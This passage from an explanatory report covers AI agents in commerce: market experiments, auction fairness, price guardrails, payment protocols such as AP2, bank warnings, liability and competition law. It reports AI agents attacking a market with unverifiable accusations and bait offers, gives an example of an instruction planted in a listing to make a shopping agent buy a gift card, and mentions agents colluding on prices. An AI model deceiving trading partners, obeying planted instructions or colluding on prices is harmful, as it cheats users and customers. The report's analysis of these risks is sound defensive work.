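Ng and Shen then used AI agents to attack the mediated market. The most effective attackers cited real trades and added accusations nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. They also sent hundreds of bait offers. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades among honest agents fell by 28.5%, and over the whole run honest agents earned 13.3% less. The market kept working because agents that agreed on a trade could still complete it safely.

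Each of these results comes from a single run. One of the weaker attacks raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that this happened because the attackers gave honest agents extra trading partners. But if chance alone can produce a difference of that size, it could also explain mediation's 15% lead over choice of partners and the damage from the strongest attack. Chance is somewhat less likely to explain mediation's 29% lead over messages alone.

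Mediation also solves only part of the problem of fraud. A neutral program can make sure that both sides hand something over, but someone still has to check that the goods are as described, for example by testing whether a chair's arms adjust.

### Equal budgets, unequal skill

Even when every seller is honest and delivers, the better negotiator can take most of the gains from a trade. Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and suggest giving every user the same amount of a special agent currency, so that rich users have no more of it to spend than poor ones. Agents would bid this currency for shared resources, such as computing power, data or priority in a queue.

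Dworkin's standard for a fair result is the envy test. Nobody should prefer what someone else ended up with, including their unspent money. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each, and a credit they keep is worth 1 to them:

| | Value of a restaurant table | Value of a delivery slot |
|---|---|---|
| User A | 80 | 30 |
| User B | 50 | 70 |

The highest bidder wins each item and pays the loser's bid. If the agents bid these true values, A gets the table for 50 and B gets the slot for 30. Adding each item's value to the money left after paying, A's outcome is worth 80 + 50 = 130 to A, while B's would be worth 30 + 70 = 100 to A. B's outcome is worth 70 + 70 = 140 to B, while A's would be worth 50 + 50 = 100 to B, so neither agent envies the other.

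When one agent bids more skillfully than another, the auction's pricing rule determines whether equal budgets still help. Suppose two agents with 100 credits each bid for 15 hours of computing, and winners pay what they bid. The skilled agent offers 10 credits an hour and gets ten hours. The clumsy one offers 20 an hour and gets five. Its user would rather have the other agent's result, so the outcome fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal. If every winner instead pays the lowest winning bid, the clumsy agent pays 10 an hour for its five hours and keeps 50 credits. A well-chosen pricing rule can protect weak bidders from overpaying, but not from having an agent that misunderstands what its user wants.

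Tomašev and colleagues recognise that more capable agents may bid better or get more out of what they win, and experiments with sealed bids suggest they are right. In *Market-Bench*, shops run by AI agents bid for stock in sealed auctions, and their wealth became more unequal over time. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that bid for customers with hidden preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at winning customers and Claude Opus 4.6 among the best at making a profit, but even the strongest agent earned less than a third of what was possible with hindsight. Neither study tested equal budgets as a remedy, so neither shows how much difference they would make.

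False identities are a serious threat to this rule, because a person with five accounts would get five budgets. Users could also sell their credits for ordinary money, which would give wealthier users an advantage again. The scheme suits resources that a community shares, but it wouldn't help someone buying a desk chair with her own dollars.

### Mediators that steer the choice of agent

Ng and Shen's mediator carries out trades. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator that acts earlier, when people choose their agents. It is a platform that restricts, rewards or recommends certain agents.

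Sometimes a promise is enough. Recall the two firms whose agents work badly together if one uses ordinary language and the other a rigid format. Suppose the platform promises 8 points to any firm that chooses ordinary language and meets a partner using the rigid format. These are the payoffs, with Firm 1's first:

| | Firm 2 uses ordinary language | Firm 2 uses the rigid format |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses ordinary language** | 5, 3 | 6, −2 |
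| **Firm 1 uses the rigid format** | −2, 6 | 3, 5 |

Ordinary language is now the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. Both choose it, so the platform never has to pay. The result favours Firm 1, but the platform could instead toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both. Each firm would then average 4 points, and neither would gain by ignoring the advice, since it loses 2 points in a mismatch.

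Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediators on the GLEE bargaining data. Restricting both players to Google's Gemini models raised their predicted combined payoff by about 11%. The restriction had to exclude one old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, because both players might otherwise have settled on it and done worse than with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models produced the larger gain reported earlier, about 30%. Players received vouchers only if both followed the recommendation, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original combined payoff.

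A mediator has to know how every pair of models performs to choose well, and new releases make that knowledge outdated every few months. The mediator may also have its own interests. A platform that sells models could restrict users to its own models and claim that this benefits everyone. Users who disliked a recommendation could claim to follow it while running a different model, unless the platform hosted the agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can discourage innovation and that some markets may correct themselves. They argue for working out when mediation helps rather than using it everywhere.

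### Should agents reveal their model?

A lighter rule would require each side to disclose which model represents it. In Project Deal, users of weaker agents gave no sign of noticing their losses. Disclosure might at least prompt such users to upgrade or check the price themselves.

It would be useful to know a model's vendor as well as its rank. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, changing which of two vendors' flagship models was the seller shifted the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Swapping a stronger and a weaker model from the same vendor shifted it by about 17 points.

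But the other side can use the label too. A car dealer that learns it is facing a weak agent can open with a higher price. Telling users about their own agent's record would be safer than announcing its weaknesses to everyone it deals with. Disclosure can also divide a market. In Diagon, agents traded less with other model families once they could see each agent's family. A model's name doesn't reveal its instructions, which can matter just as much, and a false label would be hard to detect from an agent's messages. No one seems to have tested whether disclosure narrows the gap in prices.

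### Blocking deals that lose money

Some bad deals are easy to recognise from the price. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes software that checks the price in each action a negotiating agent proposes, before the agent can carry it out. The software rejects prices above the buyer's limit or below the seller's minimum, replaces the rejected proposal according to a fixed rule, and then checks the replacement.

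The check has to be separate from any measure of how well the agent bargains. In that study's negotiations, a seller's score is the sale price minus the seller's minimum, minus 0.1 for each round. A seller with a $30 minimum that gets $95 after five rounds therefore earns a high score of 64.5, even if the buyer had a limit of $80 and should never have agreed.

Weak models need this protection most, since the baseline models made nearly all the loss-making deals in the main negotiations run by Liang and Xu. But better models can also make such deals. Zhu and colleagues found that o4-mini sometimes sold below cost when the buyer had very little money, although it kept to its limits at every other budget.

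Software that checks orders against a demand forecast can approve a bad order if the forecast is wrong. Liang and Xu's shop expects to earn $4,561 from 80 units when demand is high, so the software should reject an order for 80 units at $4,700. But if the shop forecasts high demand and demand turns out to be low, the same software would approve 80 units for $3,500, and the shop would sell about 40 of them for $2,400.

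The other side can also move part of the price into a delivery charge or another fee, so the check should cover the full cost. The check should be used only to block deals. If an agent accepts every offer that passes, a seller can start at $100, lower the price a dollar at a time and sell at exactly the buyer's limit.

### Training agents on how the market turns out

Most of these rules don't change the agents. Karten and colleagues trained an agent instead, because instructions to hold prices steady or to distrust sellers had failed in the hardest versions of Agent Bazaar's markets. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model. The model acted in a simulated market, received a score for the outcome, and became more likely to repeat choices that scored well. Training adjusted only about 116 million parameters, which were added to the model, and the price-war version of the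 training took about a day on a single chip.

In the price-war market, the score rewarded stability as well as profit. At first, all five firms had instructions to keep prices above cost. As more firms survived, the training gave those instructions to fewer firms, so the model had to cope with more aggressive competitors. In the false-identity market, 40% of a buyer's score came from detecting false accounts, 30% from its gains and 30% from the health of the market. As the buyer improved, the number of false accounts rose from three to about seven out of 12.

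| Measure | Before or early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that survived the price war | 21% | 87% |
| Untrained competitors that survived | 0% | 68% |
| False accounts detected | 88% | 92% |

Firms trained not to follow prices down kept the whole market from collapsing, which also protected untrained competitors. However, these runs lasted 32 simulated days, compared with 365 in the main experiment, so firms had much less time to fail. The training also never got past the stage where at least three of the five firms had the stabilising instructions.

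Prices settled near $2.00 for a product that cost $1 to make, so it is unclear whether customers were paying for stability or for a lack of competition. Training every seller to ignore price cuts could undo the measures against collusion. A firm whose seller ignored price cuts would also have to accept losing sales to any rival that undercut it.

Detection of false identities rose only from 88% to 92%, which could be ordinary fluctuation because it varied between 87% and 95% during training. More encouragingly, detection stayed high while the number of false accounts more than doubled. The trained buyer still bought from false accounts at a rate of 11%, and its rate of buying from honest sellers varied between 17% and 33%, which Karten and colleagues interpret as caution.

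They also rated 20 models on a combined score for stability, resistance to fraud, welfare and profit. The trained model came first with 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. Only the trained model had practised in the markets used for the test, so the ranking mostly shows that such behaviour can be taught with few resources. The trained agents also faced opponents that never learned. A real deceiver could study what the buyer looks for and change its listings, or abandon its accounts before their reputations exposed it.

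## Identity, payment authorisation and legal responsibility

A market can fine a dishonest seller or stop an overspending agent only if someone can establish who is behind that seller or agent. Payment disputes raise the same problem. Suppose a woman's bank statement shows $199 for gold trainers that an AI agent bought, and she says she never wanted them. The bank has to find out whether the agent was hers, what she had allowed it to buy, and what it agreed with the shop.

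An ordinary card payment leaves little evidence of this. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that today's payment systems assume a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust. Google announced the protocol, known as AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords. The group's head, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the growth of agent shopping depends on being able to confirm who is behind a transaction.

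### One purchase under Google's protocol

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and any later change to the record makes the signature invalid. Each purchase has two mandates. The "checkout mandate" covers what the agent buys and goes to the shop. The "payment mandate" covers the amount and method of payment and goes to the companies that handle the money.

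The documentation gives the example of a $199 pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" trainers in a women's size 9. Suppose the user sets a limit of $200 and lets her agent buy them while she is away:

1. The agent tells her what it thinks she wants and drafts two "open" mandates. One names the shoe and the shop, and the other sets the $200 limit and the card to use.
2. A separate screen, which must run on ordinary code instead of an AI model, shows her these terms. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the screen signs them. The mandates include the agent's own key, so no other agent can use them.
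3. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The shop sends back a signed checkout with the shoe, the $199 price, the delivery terms and a 30-day return policy.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this particular purchase. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, which is a short code calculated from its text.
5. The company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against her limit. It then issues a token, which stands in for the card number.
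6. The shop checks that the basket matches the checkout it signed and meets her conditions.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout before taking the money. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the shop raised the price to $219 after step 3, the hash would no longer match. All the checks have to run in ordinary code, even if the shop uses an AI agent, so a persuasive message can't change their results. In the documentation's example, the agent signs the purchase 19 seconds after the open mandate was created, and the mandate expires after an hour. If the user is present, she can skip the open mandates and approve the finished basket herself.

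### What a mandate stops

Suppose an instruction planted in a listing tells the agent to buy a $150 gift card. The card isn't on the list of approved items, so the shop should reject the order. If the agent tries to spend $250 on the shoes, the wallet should refuse to issue a token.

The protection is weaker if the shop is dishonest, because the shop itself checks the items. The wallet receives only the payee and the amount, so it would accept a $150 payment to an approved shop even if the items were wrong. The signed records would still help the user in a dispute.

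AP2 also has a version in which the agent's provider signs with its own key on the user's behalf. The documentation's example appears to work this way. The mandate then proves only that the provider claims the user approved the purchase, which is poor protection against a provider that secretly serves someone else.

Mandates do not stop an authorised purchase that is a bad deal. If the user pays $199 for trainers that another shop sells for $150, she overpays by $49, but every signature is still valid. AP2's standard conditions cover shops, items, amounts, payment methods and dates, but not whether a price is good. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 within a wider shopping protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. The record may weaken the user's complaint, because it shows that she agreed to pay up to $200.

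Developers can add new conditions to AP2 if they define exactly how to check them. A condition could require the price to be within 5% of the lowest price at three named shops. A condition for a used desk chair would be harder to write, because the standard condition for items lists product codes, and nobody can list the code of a chair that isn't on sale yet.

AP2 keeps the user's limit from the shop during the negotiation by sending the payment mandate to the wallet and the processor after the shop has signed its price. This matters because an agent that reveals its limit can lose the whole surplus. But AP2 allows a shop to act as its own processor, and such a shop might see the limit and remember it for the next negotiation.

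A fake shop can also sign a checkout. The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found websites impersonating established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. The publication argues that most of the major protocols address whether shops can trust buyers, and that far less attention has gone to whether buyers can trust shops. PayPal, for instance, automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants for sales through AI services, treating their PayPal membership as a sign of legitimacy.

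### Rival systems

OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol later in September 2025. It is narrower than AP2 and focuses on the checkout. Stripe issues a token that works only at one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. This limits what a thief can buy with a stolen token, but the token carries less evidence of what the user asked for.

OpenAI later scaled back checkout inside ChatGPT. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* quotes the view that this was an early sign that shoppers lacked trust and product data was inconsistent. *Building Trust for Agent-Led Purchases*, from the newsletter The Agentic Shift, reports that OpenAI sent purchases through other companies' apps instead. With Wallet, OpenAI is again letting agents pay.

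The card networks started instead by asking whether the agent itself is legitimate. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, the company vets agents through a process called "Know Your Agent". Its Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops verify an agent by the signature on the agent's web requests. Visa also marks agents' purchases so that banks can apply different fraud rules to them. According to The Agentic Shift's *The checkout page is gone*, Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, which builds on AP2 and provides a signed record of what the user authorised.

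| System | What it mainly establishes | How it limits payment |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The user approved the purchase or the conditions it meets | Signed limits on items, shops, amounts and dates |
| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The user's payment is meant for this shop | A token for one shop, with a maximum amount and an expiry date |
| Visa's tools | Visa has vetted the agent | A token tied to one agent |
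| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The user authorised the purchase | Builds on AP2 and Mastercard's own agent payments |

These systems can work together, since a shop may want to know both whose agent it is dealing with and what that agent is allowed to buy. But shops have to choose which to support before the standards are settled, as The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* points out.

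EMVCo, which manages the technical standard for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for comments. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it would let shops, banks and card networks see what the consumer had authorised, information they don't routinely share today. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents.

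Identity checks may be lagging behind payments. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, compares this to the early years of online shopping, when companies built ways to accept cards remotely before they built good fraud checks. The resulting fraud cost the industry billions.

An agent can also avoid all these systems by filling in a shop's ordinary checkout page, which is how agents placed most of the orders Forter tracked in late November. Shops that block identified agents give providers a reason to keep using that page.

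### The warning from six banks

On September 22, 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. They said customers were keen on the technology but that it was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

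The banks said customers feared that agents would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose money to scams, and didn't know who would help them if this happened. An agent may also ask for a customer's card details and type them straight into a website, or steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reports that the banks also warned of criminals impersonating agents and shops, and of a sharp rise in payment disputes for merchants.

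The banks want businesses to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, protect customers' data and explain how agents make decisions. They also want consumers and shops to be free to choose their AI services, and different AI systems to work together. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they asked for a record of what the customer requested and authorised, and of what happened before and after payment.

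A mandate covers the agent's authority and the final terms, but not the conversation that led to them. If a user asked for blue trainers and then approved gold ones without reading the screen, only the conversation would show the agent's mistake. But keeping the conversation could expose her budget, her health or her reasons for buying.

These are proposals, not rules, and the banks plan to discuss them with policymakers. The banks also have a stake in them because they often have to handle disputes and refunds. The proposals came late. Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that other payment companies were already pressing ahead. A month later, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts.

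### Who bears the loss

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, because agency law deals with people or companies that act for others. Courts therefore generally treat what the software does as an act of whoever uses it. The appeals court took a similar view when it treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the user's tool. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

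A contract can be binding despite an obvious pricing error. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. The judges considered what the programmer on the profiting side had known and intended when he wrote the trading program. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes a rule for each price it offers.

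The table gives a simplified picture of what happens when a consumer's agent buys from a business:

| What went wrong | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spent more than the user allowed | She may bear the loss if she gave the agent her payment details | Her bank must usually refund a payment she didn't authorise |
| The agent bought the wrong item within its limits | Depends mostly on the shop's return policy | She can usually cancel within 14 days |
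| The seller lied about the item | She has a claim against the seller | She has a claim against the seller |
| The agent paid too much | She bears the loss unless the shop accepts returns | She bears the loss unless she cancels in time |

American law is least clear in the first case. For debit cards and electronic bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card quickly. But the limit doesn't cover payments made by a person she gave her card or login details to. CBA, a trade group for American retail banks, warns that this exception could make consumers liable for their agents' mistakes.

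Under the official commentary on the Act's rules, a consumer who gives someone her card is fully liable even if that person spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop. If software counts as such a person, which is unsettled, she might not get her money back from the bank even with a mandate proving that the agent broke its limit. The mandate could still help her claim against the agent's provider or a shop that ignored it.

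In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. The bank has to prove that she did, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough. She can still bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment if she was grossly negligent, for example in protecting her login details. It is less clear whether signing an open mandate counts as consent to a purchase her agent chooses later. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) discussed whether existing payment law can handle such payments or has structural gaps.

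British bank customers may have another protection if a scammer deceives their agent. Banks must reimburse many people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000 (Freshfields, 2026). Freshfields, a law firm, warns that a similar rule for agents could be expensive because they can authorise many payments very quickly. If one trick worked on 10,000 customers' agents at £100 each, the firms would owe £1 million. Freshfields suggests that the firms agree in advance to share such losses with the agents' developers.

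If a seller describes goods falsely, the buyer has a claim against the seller, provided she can find them. British and EU law require goods from a business to match their description, whether or not a person read it. Rules against misleading advertising are harder to apply, because they usually depend on how an average consumer would react. No consumer would see an instruction hidden in a listing for an agent, for example.

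A buyer who was outbargained has the weakest claim, since paying too much isn't normally a legal wrong. She may still have a right to cancel, depending on where she lives. A shopper in Paris who pays $199 for trainers and learns within 14 days that she could have paid $150 can return them, though she may have to pay for postage. In Ohio, whether she can return them depends on the shop's policy. The right to cancel doesn't normally cover purchases from private sellers or hotel bookings for fixed dates, and it doesn't help a buyer who never learns of the lower price.

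She will also find it hard to recover the money from the agent's provider. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product if it goes on the market after December 8, 2026. But they cover injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, not the loss from paying an inflated price.

UK regulators were still working on these questions in 2026. A Treasury Committee report listed by the Payments Association called for comprehensive guidance on AI and consumer protection from the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's financial regulator. The regulator's Mills Review of AI in retail finance came out in July, according to KPMG's *Bringing customers with you*.

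### Pricing software without an agreement

Competition law is also based on what people and companies do. In the United States, the EU and the UK, competitors may not agree to fix prices. A seller that only watches its rivals and matches their prices generally does nothing illegal, even if customers pay more as a result.

Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement is no defence. In 2015, the American poster seller David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing prices on Amazon with competitors, partly by writing code to apply the agreed prices. Cases in which several firms use the same pricing software are harder. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of helping landlords share confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any confidential data RealPage used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. But in *Gibson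 v. Cendyn*, also in 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels hadn't restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software.

The programs that learned to retaliate in Calvano and colleagues' experiment did not share data or messages. Firms that used such programs independently would probably not break laws against price-fixing, although their customers would pay nearly as much as under a cartel. If the agents instead agreed on prices by message, as some did in simulated vending businesses, a regulator would have a stronger case. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee. No American court seems to have decided whether two AI agents can form a price-fixing agreement for their owners.

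Recent state laws change some of this. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 1, 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data. It bans using them as part of a price-fixing agreement, and bans anyone who uses or distributes such a tool from coercing others to adopt its prices. The ban on coercion applies even without an agreement between competitors.

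The law also makes it easier to sue under California's competition law. Plaintiffs no longer have to rule out at the start that the sellers acted independently, and they can demand evidence if their claim is plausible. Language models may leave more evidence than older software did, since Fish and colleagues' agents wrote down their plans to avoid price wars.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to rented housing. It targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents. Neither state's law clearly covers two sellers whose separate agents learn to keep prices high.

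### Registering agents

Hadfield and Koh argue that markets need new institutions because the existing ones were built by and for humans. Legal identity is one of these existing institutions. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and companies today must register before they can sue. AI agents have no comparable system of legal identity.

One option Hadfield and Koh discuss is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a legally accountable person or company. A cheated buyer would then know whom to sue. But the law rarely holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and a user who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea what it will do. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect registration to require new liability rules too, which would affect how developers build agents.

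The other option is to treat an agent as a legal person, as the law already treats a corporation. The agent could be sued in its own name and would need assets that a court could seize. If an agent holds $500 and causes a loss of $10,000, the victim recovers at most $500. An owner who has already taken out the profits would have little reason to prevent such losses, unless the law also required insurance or a larger deposit.

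Registration would also allow lasting records of how agents behave, but Hadfield and Koh are unsure how long such records should last. A permanent blacklist would punish an agent for one accidental breach, perhaps even after its developer had fixed the fault. Long records can also lead buyers to favour a few established agents. If agents can erase or falsify their records, however, cooperation may break down. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licensing agents that work in fields such as law or finance, much as human professionals are licensed, and creating platforms where only approved agents may trade.

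One objection to registration and testing is the cost. Suppose they cost $200 a year. This adds half a cent to each purchase for an agent that makes 40,000 a year, but $10 for an agent that makes 20, which could be more than the agent saves.

A register that links every agent to a person could also threaten privacy by linking that person's purchases to one another. AP2 reduces this problem by letting an agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that each company needs to check. A shop could similarly confirm that an agent is registered without learning whose it is, but someone would still have to keep that person's name in case a court demanded it.

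Registration could also protect established companies from competition. Large providers can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over millions of users, and a company that controls approval could keep rivals out. Visa already decides which agents pass its vetting, and Amazon decides which may enter its store. A public register with the same published test for everyone would be harder to abuse, though a test thorough enough to catch dangerous agents might still cost too much for small developers. Exempting small purchases would help them, but a fraudster could then split one large theft into hundreds of exempt purchases.
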